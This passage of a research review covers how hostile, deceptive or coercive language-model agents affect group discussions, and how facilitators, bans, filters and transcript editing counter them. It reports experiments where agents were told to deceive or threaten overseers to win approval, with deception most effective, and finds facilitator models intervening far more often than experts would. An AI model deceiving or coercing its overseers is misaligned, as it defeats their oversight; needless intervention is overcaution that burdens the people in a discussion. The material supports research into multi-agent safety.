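| Instruction | All runs | Runs with a valid attempt | Got its preferred time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

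Deception worked best on every measure. Coercion looks much weaker across all runs than in valid attempts, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of the runs that called for it. When agents did attempt it, coercion raised approvals by about 30 points for the code and the research report but had no effect on the data-protection plan. But selecting runs by what the agent did can exaggerate an effect, and in an estimate that avoids this, coercion raised approvals by at most 9.5 points.

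In the negotiations, agents that applied pressure often either got their preferred meeting time or ended with no agreement. Agents with no instruction to exert influence got their preferred time in 2.7% of runs. An agent scored 1 for that time, 0.5 for an acceptable compromise, and 0 for a costly time or no meeting. Even if every remaining run had ended in an acceptable compromise, the average score would be 0.78 for deception, 0.54 for coercion and 0.51 for persuasion. An agent that accepted a compromise every time would score 0.50. Negotiations broke down most often when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it tended to offer a compromise that the other agent turned down. The coercion runs also allowed eight turns instead of twelve, so some may have run out of turns.

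The overseers mostly noticed threats and disregarded them. When they rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77% of the time. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as the reason. Agents that threatened more did not get more approvals. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in the oversight settings and won approval in 18% of its coercion runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in all of theirs and won approval in 13% and 12%, respectively.

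The three methods overlap, which makes it harder to attribute an effect to any one of them. False claims appeared in 57% of the persuasion runs in the oversight settings and 42% of the coercion runs, compared with 3.5% when agents had no instruction to exert influence. Part of the apparent effect of persuasion or threats may therefore come from false claims. Some approvals may also come from persistence, because agents instructed to exert influence could continue after a rejection, whereas runs without that instruction ended at the overseer's first decision. This affects all three methods, so the order of their effects is more reliable than the sizes.

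Coercion is the closest of the three to hostility, but a threat can be made courteously and changes what the other agent stands to lose, whereas an insult changes only the tone. The weak effect of threats gives some reason to expect that insults would also do little to change a decision, but it isn't a test of insults. The broken negotiations resemble the hostile debates in that an agent refuses to give way. Mangold's debaters could not walk away, so a refusal prolonged the debate, while in the negotiations it could leave both users without a meeting.

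### Why the effects are hard to rank

The hostile agents' win rate and the adversary's effect on accuracy do not show whether hostile agents or adversaries are more harmful, because they measure different outcomes. With Llama, hostile agents won about 61% of debates, 11 points more than chance. These debates were on questions where either side could reasonably win, so the win rate measures which side gave in, not how often the answer was wrong. An adversary lowered the accuracy of groups using a different, much smaller Llama model by up to 25 points.

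Agreement with the opponent's answer is a fairer common measure, since it applies to both kinds of question. In the 2024 experiment, agreement with the adversary rose by 10 to 43 points among the four weaker models. In Qian's opinion committees, secret instructions to oppose a colleague raised the rate of switching by about one point. False argument appears to have had the larger effect, but Qian's models were newer, the questions had no correct answer, and a switch could be to any option. Those differences might account for the whole gap.

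False arguments can also fail badly. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates of 20 rounds each about the cause of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One agent had no assigned view. The other had to argue that human activity was the main cause, argue that natural processes were, or remain neutral. Both agents rated their views from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes).

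The agents with no assigned view moved 0.52 points towards natural causes when their opponent argued for that view, but they also moved 0.26 points in that direction when it argued for human causes. Arguing the false case therefore moved them about a quarter of a point further towards natural causes than arguing the true one. The agents arguing for natural causes moved 1.3 points towards human causes themselves, which was more than they moved their opponents. The adversary in the 2024 experiment could not be persuaded in this way, because the researchers reminded it of its answer every round. An agent arguing for a false claim may have to hold its position for the claim to do much damage.

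### Crossing tone with truth

No study of discussions among agents seems to have tested the same agent in all four combinations of polite or rude and right or wrong. Several have varied something close to one of these two factors.

Siahkamari and colleagues independently varied the side an agent was assigned and whether it was instructed to manipulate. The instruction had no consistent effect, but this does not isolate the effect of a hostile manner, since a manipulative agent may well be charming. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The more peers labelled as authorities backed an answer, the more often the model chose it, whether it was right or wrong. A cue unrelated to the argument can therefore make a model more likely to accept either a true or a false answer. Rudeness might make both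 less likely to be accepted, but it could also work differently.

Other experiments change only the style of false claims. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent make a decision after reading five advisers, some of whom defended a wrong answer. When three advisers did so, stressing their credentials, their logic or the emotions at stake did not further reduce the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the 14-billion-parameter version, stressing credentials or logic lowered accuracy further on knowledge questions. On questions about social stereotypes, all three styles lowered it by up to 7 points when the text left the answer open, but not when the text settled it. A single wrong adviser also did more damage with three paragraphs than with one sentence. None of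 the advisers was hostile, and none used these styles to defend a correct answer.

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), a neutral agent gives the truth, an emphatic one defends a falsehood, and a third model judges between them. If the judge chooses wrongly, either the falsehood or the emphasis could be responsible. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* by rewording both true and false claims. Randomly chosen persuasion techniques cut the accuracy of automated fact-checkers by up to 18 points, even when the programs had the right evidence. Manipulative wording did the most damage, partly because it removed concrete details, whereas an insult can be added to an argument without changing the rest of it. The programs also weren't taking part in a discussion.

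In the tests that best isolate tone, people ask a single model questions politely or rudely. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very polite wording changed accuracy by between about −1 and +2 points compared with very rude wording, and most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did slightly better with rude questions than polite ones. So rudeness alone does little to stop a model from working out an answer, though it might still affect whether the model accepts an answer from somebody else.

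The experiment on tone proposed earlier could settle this with a second set of messages. On a question with a known answer, the opponent would argue for the truth in half of the debates and for a falsehood in the other half. In the museum example, where the evidence shows that free entry raises visitor numbers, the four messages might be:

| | Civil | Insulting |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Visits rose by a fifth after the fee went." | "Only a fool would miss that visits rose by a fifth after the fee went." |
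| **False** | "Visits fell by a fifth after the fee went." | "Only a fool would miss that visits fell by a fifth after the fee went." |

With *M* again the share of agents that move to the opponent's side, researchers could calculate how much an insult changes the pull of each kind of claim:

- effect on a true claim = *M*(insulting, true) − *M*(civil, true)
- effect on a false claim = *M*(insulting, false) − *M*(civil, false)

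If insults made agents discount whatever they read, the effects on true and false claims would both be negative. A rude liar would then be less dangerous than a polite one, but agents would also be more likely to reject a correct answer from a rude agent. If only the effect on true claims were negative, rudeness would make agents more likely to reject corrections without protecting them against lies.

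## Group size, speaking order and who hears whom

The debates in which hostile agents usually won had only two participants. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold list this as a limitation, and Mangold left for future work the question of how large a team must be to absorb one toxic member. Nobody seems to have tested that since. Experiments with false claims suggest that adding members gives little protection by itself. The outcome also depends on how early the disruptive agent speaks and how many other agents read its messages.

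### From a pair to a group

Whether a larger group is better protected against a hostile member depends partly on the decision rule. If decisions must be unanimous, one holdout can block them in a group of any size. Under majority rule, two other members are enough to outvote a hostile one, though it may still influence how they vote.

Huang and colleagues measured this influence for a false claim by placing one adversarial agent with either one or nine ordinary agents. On the same questions, 45.6% of the ordinary agents in pairs and 39.3% of those in groups ended with the false answer, a difference that could be due to chance. The adversary wrote half of the messages in a pair and a tenth in a group, but it repeated its claim equally often in both because every agent spoke once in each of 16 rounds.

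Extra peers can also adopt the false answer and then spread it. In groups with three adversaries, an agent had a 9% chance of adopting the false answer in a given round if none of its ordinary peers held it, and a 66% chance if five or more did. Peer pressure may not explain the whole increase, because models may be easier to mislead on some questions, and on those questions more peers would hold the false answer and more agents would switch to it.

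Ko and colleagues found more resistance to a single wrong adviser. Most of their models withstood one or two wrong advisers out of five, and accuracy collapsed only when three formed a majority. The difference may be because their decision-maker did not receive the same claim for 16 rounds.

Other results on size also conflict. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied group size from 10 to 40 agents and kept the share who privately opposed a policy at 80%. Conformity stayed between 55% and 65%, with no trend. However, the prompt told the opponents to fit in, so the result is weak evidence about agents without that instruction. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that its measure of unsupported claims rose from 0.094 with three agents to 0.157 with twelve, and attributes the rise to claims having more routes to spread. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*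 (2026) reports that the effect of persistently extreme agents depends on the model, their share of the group and the setting. There is probably no single size at which a group can withstand one hostile member.

### The first speaker's advantage

In Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold's two-agent debates, the agent that spoke first won more than half the time with every model. With Llama, it won 69% of the time when arguing for the proposition and 68% when arguing against it. The corresponding rates were 66% and 66% with GPT-OSS, and 58% and 62% with Mistral.

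One suggested explanation is anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received and adjust too little afterwards. If the first speaker says that free entry would cost the museum £2 million a year, the second may argue that the true figure is £1.5 million, without asking whether the museum would lose money at all.

They also point to language models' tendency to agree with others. That could explain why debates end in concessions, but both debaters share the tendency, so it can't by itself explain why the second speaker concedes more often. The judge that decides when to stop the debate reads it in the same order and may contribute to the effect. A simple test of anchoring would be to have both agents write their opening statements before seeing each other's. If the first speaker's advantage disappeared, it would have come from the second speaker reading the opponent's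 case before writing its own.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested speaking order in groups of three, made up of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading everything written so far, and a majority vote in the last round decided the answer. The researchers used 798 multiple-choice questions and ten pairings of models, and changed only whether the stronger model spoke before or after the two weaker ones.

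Their measure of influence covers questions on which the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone, and on which the group chose one of those two answers:

strong agent's influence = questions on which the group chose the strong model's answer / all such questions

When the strong agent spoke last instead of first, its influence fell from 79.8% to 58.8% and the group's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. The loss of accuracy was small partly because the two sides often agreed from the start and the weak models were sometimes right.

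Anchoring may not account for the whole 21-point difference. A strong agent that speaks last follows two weak agents, which are copies of the same model and often support the same answer, so it can be outnumbered as well as late. Placing it between the two weak agents would help to separate these effects.

A first speaker may gain its advantage by shaping what the next agents write. Its position at the top of the transcript doesn't seem to be the source. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents wrote their views independently and the researchers changed only the order in which others read them. The later views had more influence in that experiment.

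### Making the late speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues then tried to restore the strong agent's influence by changing the agents' personalities. They kept the strong agent last and added instructions based on two traits from personality psychology: agreeableness, or willingness to accommodate others, and extraversion, or assertiveness and expressiveness. The table gives the changes in percentage points compared with no personality instruction:

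| Instruction | Given to | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreeableness | Strong agent | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| | Weak agents | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| High agreeableness | Strong agent | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| | Weak agents | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Low extraversion | Strong agent | −4.1 | −2.5 |
| | Weak agents | +3.9 | +0.8 |
| High extraversion | Strong agent | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| | Weak agents | +3.9 | +0.1 |

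Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered a little under half of the influence it had lost by speaking last and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well gave the strong agent even more influence, but the group's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weak agents sometimes had something useful to add, and the group did worse when they deferred too readily.

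Extraversion had no consistent effect. Whichever side was instructed to show high or low extraversion lost a few points of influence. High extraversion mainly produced longer messages.

The remedy works only if the designer knows which agent is more likely to be right. The same instruction made the group less accurate when the weak agents received it. The instruction would also strengthen a disruptive agent, since an agent that refuses to accommodate others gains influence regardless of how good its answer is. This fits the earlier evidence that hostile agents win largely because they rarely concede.

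### When the hostile agent opens

A hostile agent that speaks first may benefit both from going first and from its reluctance to yield. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold report win rates by speaking order and for hostile agents separately, and don't show how often a hostile agent won when it spoke first or when it spoke second.

As a rough guide, suppose the two advantages simply add up. With Llama, the first speaker won 68% of debates, 18 points above an even chance, and the hostile agent won 61%, or 11 points above. A hostile first speaker would then win 79% of its debates (50 + 18 + 11), and a hostile second speaker 43% (50 − 18 + 11). The first two columns of figures below are averages over the two sides of the debate, and the last two are estimates made in this way:

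| Model | First speaker wins | Hostile agent wins | Hostile agent wins when first | Hostile agent wins when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 68% | 61% | 79% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS | 66% | 63% | 79% | 46% |
| Mistral | 60% | 75% | 85% | 65% |

On these estimates, a hostile Llama or GPT-OSS agent that speaks second would lose more often than it wins. Letting an ordinary agent speak first might be enough to offset the hostile agent's advantage, though not with Mistral.

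The advantages may not add up in this way. An agent that almost never concedes might win from either position, in which case speaking first would help it less. The existing transcripts could settle the matter. If *W* is a win rate, the two comparisons are:

- effect of order on a hostile agent = *W*(hostile, first) − *W*(hostile, second)
- effect of hostility on a first speaker = *W*(hostile, first) − *W*(civil, first)

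The civil first speakers should come from debates between two civil agents, because a civil agent debating a hostile one faces a different kind of opponent.

In the experiment on hostile tone in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, the hostile agent was always the first to answer the human post, so the results don't show whether an insult has less effect once a civil discussion is under way.

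### Chains, trees and open discussions

Groups also differ in who replies to whom. Take four agents, A, B, C and D, discussing the museum's entrance fee:

- **Chain:** B answers A, C answers B, and D answers C.
- **Tree:** B, C and D each answer A, and further agents may answer each of them.
- **Fully connected group:** every agent reads and can answer every other.

Discussions with the same pattern of replies can differ in what each agent reads. If agents A, B, C and D reply in a chain, D might read only C's message, a summary of the discussion or the full transcript. If A writes an insult and D reads only C's message, the insult can affect D only through its effect on what B and C write.

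*State Contamination* compared chains and trees of agents using matched runs in which the first agent was either hostile or neutral. When later agents read a memory summary and the message they were answering, a hostile first agent raised the average toxicity of their messages by 0.168 in a chain but only 0.039 in a tree. In the hostile runs, the last reply had an average toxicity of 0.147 in the chain and 0.009 in the tree.

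Much of the difference may come from the share of later messages that replied directly to the hostile one. The chain had four messages and the paper's standard tree had 40. If the hostile message was at the root, one of the three later messages in the chain replied to it, compared with three of 39 in the tree. The first share is 4.3 times the second, and the average shifts differ by the same factor. This match is partly a coincidence, because hostility in the chain also reached agents that never saw the original message.

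A lower average shift can still mean more hostility in total. Multiplying the average shift by the number of later messages gives about 0.5 for the chain (0.168 × 3) and 1.5 for the tree (0.039 × 39). A user reading one random reply would be better off in the tree, but a moderator who has to deal with every abusive reply might have more work there.

The study also tested hostile agents that replied several times. The table gives the average shift in toxicity with full transcripts, leaving out the hostile agent's own messages:

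| Reply pattern | One hostile message | Several hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.268 | – |
| Tree | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| Tree with links between branches | 0.034 | 0.155 |
| Wide, shallow tree | 0.025 | 0.060 |

Repetition at least doubled the shift in every pattern where the researchers tested it, but the estimates are imprecise. For the ordinary tree, the 95% interval runs from 0.013 to 0.220 with one hostile message and from 0.087 to 0.388 with several. The increase is clearest in the tree with links between branches.

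### When ordinary agents pass the message on

An agent can influence others it never addresses if its readers repeat what it said. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measured this in simulated social networks. The researchers took only the follower links from five real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts and replaced each account with a language-model agent. For ten rounds, either one agent argued for a policy statement or two argued on opposite sides. The other agents could post, comment, repost, like or do nothing. The researchers did 4,400 runs, using 55 statements and four models.

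After each round, the researchers asked every ordinary agent to choose among seven answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They used the probability the model gave to each option, *p*₁ to *p*₇, to calculate a belief score from 0 to 1:

belief = Σ *p*ₖ × (*k* − 1) / 6

They then estimated how far the score moved for each message an agent read directly from a persuader, and for each message that reached it through an agent with no instruction to persuade. The table gives the range across the four models, with positive numbers meaning movement towards agreement:

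| Persuader | Direct message | Relayed message |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, arguing in favour | −0.0007 to +0.0007 | −0.0005 to +0.0001 |
| In favour, with an opponent | +0.0025 to +0.0055 | −0.0003 to +0.0005 |
| Against, with an opponent | −0.0069 to −0.0037 | −0.0053 to −0.0004 |

When two persuaders competed, their direct messages consistently shifted agents' beliefs. An agent typically read about 50 direct messages from each side, and the researchers estimate that these moved its belief by 0.16 to 0.26 towards agreement and by 0.22 to 0.32 towards disagreement. Messages against the statement that ordinary agents relayed added a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053. Ordinary agents can therefore spread a persuader's influence, but in most cases they added much less than the persuader's direct messages.

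Despite the near-zero figures for a lone persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved towards its belief by at least 0.10. The researchers had given agents closer to the persuader a starting belief nearer to its own, so those likely to hear most from it had the least room to move, which could hide an effect of exposure. The agents might also have moved for other reasons, and runs without the persuader would help to show how much of the change it caused.

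More connections did not always help the persuader. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% of agents moved towards a lone persuader. When two persuaders competed in that network, 49% to 68% of agents moved towards the one arguing in favour, compared with 37% to 55% in the sparser networks. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, found that links between agents with different opinions helped a population converge, while links mainly between like-minded agents could preserve separate camps. Separate camps might protect some agents from a disruptive member, but could also keep corrections from reaching that member's followers. None of the agents in these studies were instructed to be hostile, so the results show how arguments spread through a network but may not apply to insults.

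### How large a minority has to be

A few agents that never change their position can sometimes overturn an agreement among many. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few interactions and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger population. Even so, populations of 24 agents settled on a shared name, usually within about 15 rounds.

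The researchers tested how stable such an agreement was by taking a population that had only ever used one of two names and adding a committed minority of agents that always used the other. If the minority was large enough, the other agents all switched to its name. Otherwise, most agents kept the old name.

The share of agents needed to overturn a name ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. It was larger for names the researchers call "strong", meaning those a population tends to settle on when starting afresh. The researchers cite a comparable experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25%.

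A single agent makes up 25% of a group of four but only 4% of a group of 24. If the threshold is 25%, one agent can reach it only in a group of four or fewer. However, the 2% result came from a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, in which 2% is a single agent. With Llama 3.1, the population abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

Critics have argued that such results could reflect data leakage, meaning that the game was already in the models' training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers respond that the populations developed preferences their individual members lacked, and that small committed minorities overturned established conventions. In the original study, they also reworded the prompts and replaced the letters with random strings, but populations still settled on some names more often than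 others.

These thresholds don't carry over directly to debates. No name is correct, and agents earn points for matching, which favours whatever name most others already use. Ordinary agents are also exposed to committed agents much less often than they would be in a debate. In a population of 24 with one committed agent, an ordinary agent meets it in one of every 23 interactions on average, so the chance that its last five interactions include such a meeting is 1 − (22/23)⁵, or about 20%. In Huang and colleagues' discussions, every agent read the adversary's message in every round. The adversary made up 10% of the group, well below the human threshold, but 44.8% of the ordinary agents ended with its false answer.

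## Moderators, facilitators and cleaning the record

A designer can intervene against a hostile agent in four main ways. Suppose an agent in the museum discussion writes, "Only a fool would keep the fee, because visits rose by a fifth in cities that dropped it."

- **Facilitator:** another agent joins the discussion and asks everyone to stick to the evidence. The insult stays in the transcript.
- **Moderator:** an agent or rule warns the author, or bans it from writing again.
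- **Output filter:** a program scores each finished message and replaces it with a placeholder if it is too toxic.
- **Record editing:** a program rewrites what later agents will read, either in the transcript or in the memory summary.

The one-on-one debates by Mangold and by Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold included none of these four interventions, since their "Moderator" only decides when to end the debate. Other researchers have tested all four and mostly found lower toxicity, but few have checked whether the group also reaches a better answer.

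### Facilitators among trolls

Tsirmpas and colleagues compared discussions without a facilitator to discussions with a facilitator given one of three sets of instructions. Under the minimal set, the facilitator only had to keep the discussion civil. The second set condensed the guidelines for human facilitators on the platform Regulation Room, which include using simple language and asking no more than two questions at a time. Under the third, "constructive communications", the facilitator had to guide and explain without giving opinions or making decisions.

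The researchers ran 30 discussions for each combination of six models and four conditions, or 720 in all. Participants took 15 turns in each discussion, and the facilitator could speak or stay silent after each turn.

Ordinary participants largely ignored the trolls until the researchers told them to react to toxic comments. With this instruction, they became more toxic as the number of trolls grew, which did not happen without it. The instruction also raised toxicity even when no trolls were present. The facilitators were therefore partly working against an instruction in the participants' prompts, and might do better or worse against hostility that arises in another way.

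| Facilitator | Participants' toxicity at the midpoint | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | – |
| Minimal instructions | 0.154 | 16% |
| Regulation Room guidelines | 0.152 | 17% |
| Constructive communications | 0.144 | 22% |

These estimates exclude the facilitator's own messages, which were calmer. All three reductions are statistically significant, but the differences between the three versions are not convincing. The best and worst differ by 0.010, less than the best one's standard error of 0.011, so detailed guidelines may add little to a simple request for civility.

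The reduction may also have little to do with what the facilitators wrote. Participants read only the last three comments, and the facilitators spoke after almost every turn. If the facilitators' messages counted towards the three, a participant usually read two of them and only one from another participant, so any calm text would have pushed insults out of view. A control agent that posted neutral remarks about the weather would show how much of the effect comes from what facilitators write.

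Tsirmpas and colleagues also examined how participants behaved straight after an intervention. Compared with minimal instructions, neither detailed strategy made a significant difference to the toxicity of their next comment. The researchers infer that facilitation works on the discussion as a whole instead of correcting individuals. But this analysis had no comparison without a facilitator, so it leaves open whether stepping in had any effect on the person addressed.

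### Knowing when to stay silent

The facilitators were prompted to intervene only when necessary, but they intervened at nearly every opportunity. The main exception was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose participants produced almost no toxic speech. Constant intervention can backfire. In one simulated discussion, other participants defended a troll against what they saw as the facilitator's overreach.

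*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) compared models' and people's judgements of when to intervene in a discussion. Ten experts in computational social science and six open models read excerpts of six comments from real discussions. They rated whether each excerpt called for positive reinforcement (such as thanking someone for a contribution), negative reinforcement (such as addressing incivility) or neither.

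Most of the experts usually preferred not to intervene, while the models opted to intervene much more often, especially to offer praise. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the majority of the models. The researchers examined the five of these where the models agreed most strongly, and found people telling stories or exchanging views with no sign of a quarrel.

A second test asked the models to predict when a discussion's real facilitator would speak next. Most predicted interventions too often in disputes among Wikipedia editors and too rarely in debates, broadcasts and other spoken discussions. The researchers suggest that safety training has made the models oversensitive to hostile language, since the Wikipedia set was the only one chosen for escalating arguments.

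A small classifier trained on such discussions did better than the language models on all five datasets, by a measure that balances missed interventions against false alarms. It caught 49% to 72% of the real interventions. However, only 32% to 42% of the interventions it proposed matched a real one, so a facilitator that followed its proposals would speak mostly when a human had stayed silent.

Both tests use human timing as the standard, but the experts often disagreed with one another, and nobody measured whether the discussions went better when a facilitator held back. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may intervene less.

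### Warnings and bans

Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, measured the effect of a moderator by running each simulated social network twice, with and without moderation. Thirty agents with different personalities posted and commented over 50 time steps. The moderated run copied everything from the original, including the topics, who replied to whom and the random seed, so an agent would write the same message in both runs unless it remembered a warning or was answering a message that had changed. The researchers used a model without safety training so that the agents' personalities could lead them to write toxic messages.

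Moderation began when a message scored above 0.6 for toxicity. Some runs gave every offender the same warning. In others, a model wrote a personal warning after reading the offender's profile and message. A third group of runs banned agents that had written more than one, two, four or eight toxic messages.

The table gives approximate averages across simulations. The last column is the remaining toxicity divided by the share of messages that remain.

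| Intervention | Change in total toxicity | Messages lost | Change in toxicity per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same warning for everyone | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Personal warning, tone left open | −8% | 0% | −8% |
| Ban after more than eight toxic messages | −6% | 4% | −2% |
| Ban after more than four | −22% | 16% | −7% |
| Ban after more than two | −38% | 32% | −9% |
| Ban after more than one | −52% | 45% | −13% |

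Bans reduce total toxicity far more than warnings do, but deleting messages at random would also reduce it. The strictest ban removed 45% of the messages and about 52% of the toxicity, so the remaining messages were only slightly less toxic on average. More than half of the removed messages were harmless, and these amounted to 27% of all content. They included the banned agents' own harmless messages and other agents' replies to deleted posts. In a group that has to reach a joint answer, a ban would also remove whatever the banned agent knew.

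Fidone and colleagues conclude, on modest evidence, that personalised warnings work better than generic ones. Generic warnings were followed by higher toxicity in two of the five simulations. Personalised warnings with no prescribed tone lowered toxicity in four, though three of those reductions were statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Personalised warnings with a prescribed tone, either empathetic or authoritative, reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3% on average.

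The personal warnings also differed from the generic one in two ways, because the model that wrote them knew both the agent's personality and what the agent had just written. Testing a warning based only on the offending message would separate the effects of the two. This matters in practice because a moderator can always read the message but seldom has a psychological profile of its author.

### Filters and edited records

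A warning tries to change what the hostile agent writes next. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, whose matched runs showed how a hostile tone travels through transcripts and summaries, also tested ways to stop it from travelling. These tests used 200 pairs of four-message chains with Llama 3.1 8B. The average shift is again the rise in the other agents' toxicity caused by the hostile one:

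| Method | Average shift | Mean toxicity of the last reply | 95th percentile of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.130 | 0.121 | 0.90 |
| Output filter | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0.65 |
| Training alone | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.78 |
| Transcript editing | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.17 |
| Summary editing | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.76 |
| Transcript and summary editing | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| All combined (editing and training) | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.10 |

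"Training" here means teaching the model to prefer its reply from the neutral run. The editing methods rewrite any message or summary that scores above 0.5 before storing it.

Editing the transcript was the best single method, cutting the average shift by about three quarters. Editing the summary as well cut it by 92%, and adding training brought the reduction to 95%, a gain that is small compared with the margins of error. Editing without training is therefore useful for anyone who runs agents on a commercial model and cannot retrain it, since it requires no access to the model's internals.

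The output filter's result is harder to interpret. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* describes the filter as replacing a toxic message with a placeholder before the message enters the transcript or the summary. That is almost the same as transcript editing, yet the remaining shift was twice as large. The paper's explanation is that the filter suppresses only the visible output while the earlier hostility continues to build up, which contradicts its description of the filter. The figure of 0.061 may therefore be for a filter that removes insults from what a user sees but leaves them where other agents can read them.

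### Why cleaning must come before summarising

A summary can pass a toxicity check and still describe a quarrel, so the order of cleaning and summarising matters:

1. An agent writes, "Only a fool would keep the fee." The message scores 0.9.
2. The summariser condenses it to "Participants disagree sharply about the fee, and the discussion has become heated." The summary scores 0.05.
3. The editor checks the summary against a threshold of 0.5 and leaves it alone.
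4. The next agent reads that it is joining a heated argument and writes a sharp reply.
5. The summariser adds that reply to the summary, and the cycle continues.

If the editor works before step 2, it finds a message that scores 0.9 and rewrites it as "The fee should go," so the summariser has no quarrel to report.

The researchers compared the two orders using GPT-4o mini. In these runs, each agent read a summary and the message it was answering. The gap is the extra toxicity in messages that follow a summary scoring below 0.5:

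| Method | Average shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewriting toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Leaving toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Rewriting toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Replacing toxic messages with a placeholder | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Cleaning the messages before they were summarised almost eliminated the gap, while cleaning the summary afterwards left more than half of it. The paper concludes that developers should clean the messages first.

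The method in the third row also acts before summarising, since the paper's formula keeps toxic messages from the summariser, but the gap remained at 0.103. The likely reason is that the next agent still read the hostile message it was answering, whereas the two successful methods left no uncleaned copy to read. Cleaning before summarising is therefore not enough if an uncleaned copy remains in the transcript.

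The 85% fall in the average shift in the second row is also puzzling. Every summary already scored below 0.5 without cleaning, so a program that rewrites only summaries above 0.5 should have changed nothing. The software may have rewritten more than the paper describes. With Llama, editing the summaries lowered the gap from 0.015 to 0.003, so late cleaning failed with only one of the two models. A better test would let agents read only the summary, and apply the same rewriting program either to the messages or to the finished summary.

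### Whether the group decides better

None of these experiments shows whether moderation changes the agents' final positions or improves their decisions. The clean-up study lists coherence, relevance and quality among the things a good method should preserve, but reports results only for toxicity. The trolls' discussions and the simulated social networks had no joint answer that could be judged right or wrong.

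In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two agents with instructions to be contrarian debate 100 topics for five rounds, under either a neutral moderator or a "Consensus Builder" that prompted them to look for common ground. Reza then compared the wording of their final positions using a similarity score, on which 1 means identical in meaning. With the Consensus Builder, more debates ended with high scores and fewer ended below 0.7. The agents' ratings of their own confidence hardly changed.

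This is evidence that a moderator can affect where a debate ends, but similarity is a crude measure of agreement. "Free entry raises visitor numbers" and "free entry lowers visitor numbers" contradict each other, but can score as highly similar because they share a subject and most of their words. In a separate experiment, a debate that Reza presents as an example of polarisation still ended with a similarity of 0.77. The agents were also contrarian rather than abusive, and none of the topics had an answer key. If one side is defending a falsehood, a moderator that steers both sides towards the middle makes the outcome worse.

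*Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) replaces the moderator with a rule about interruptions and measures the outcome by correct answers. A speaker's message appears one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the other agents choose to listen or interrupt, and rate how urgent it is for them to speak from 0 to 9. The most urgent interrupter takes over, and the rest of the message is discarded. If nobody wants to speak, the turn passes in silence. The aim is to correct a false premise before the speaker builds a long argument on it.

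The researchers tested the rule on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with three agents. When two agents started wrong and one started right, the group finished with the right answer 49.5% of the time under the rule, compared with 37.2% and 43.7% under two other methods. When only one agent started wrong, the group finished with the right answer 79.2% of the time under the rule, compared with 68.7% and 73.8% under the other two.

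These agents were mistaken but cooperative, and the rule depends on their cooperation. A hostile agent could report an urgency of 9 after every sentence and cut everyone else off. Kimura and colleagues acknowledge that the urgency ratings may not be well calibrated. An outside limit on how often each agent may interrupt would be a sensible addition if the group might contain a hostile member.

### What a cleaned message can lose

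Removing a rude message also removes any useful point it contains. The insult about the museum's entrance fee came with evidence that visits had risen by a fifth. Replacing the message with a placeholder deletes that evidence, and a careless rewrite might reduce it to "some participants favour free entry". Groups of honest agents already lose most of their critical facts over a few rounds, and an extra rewriting step could lose more.

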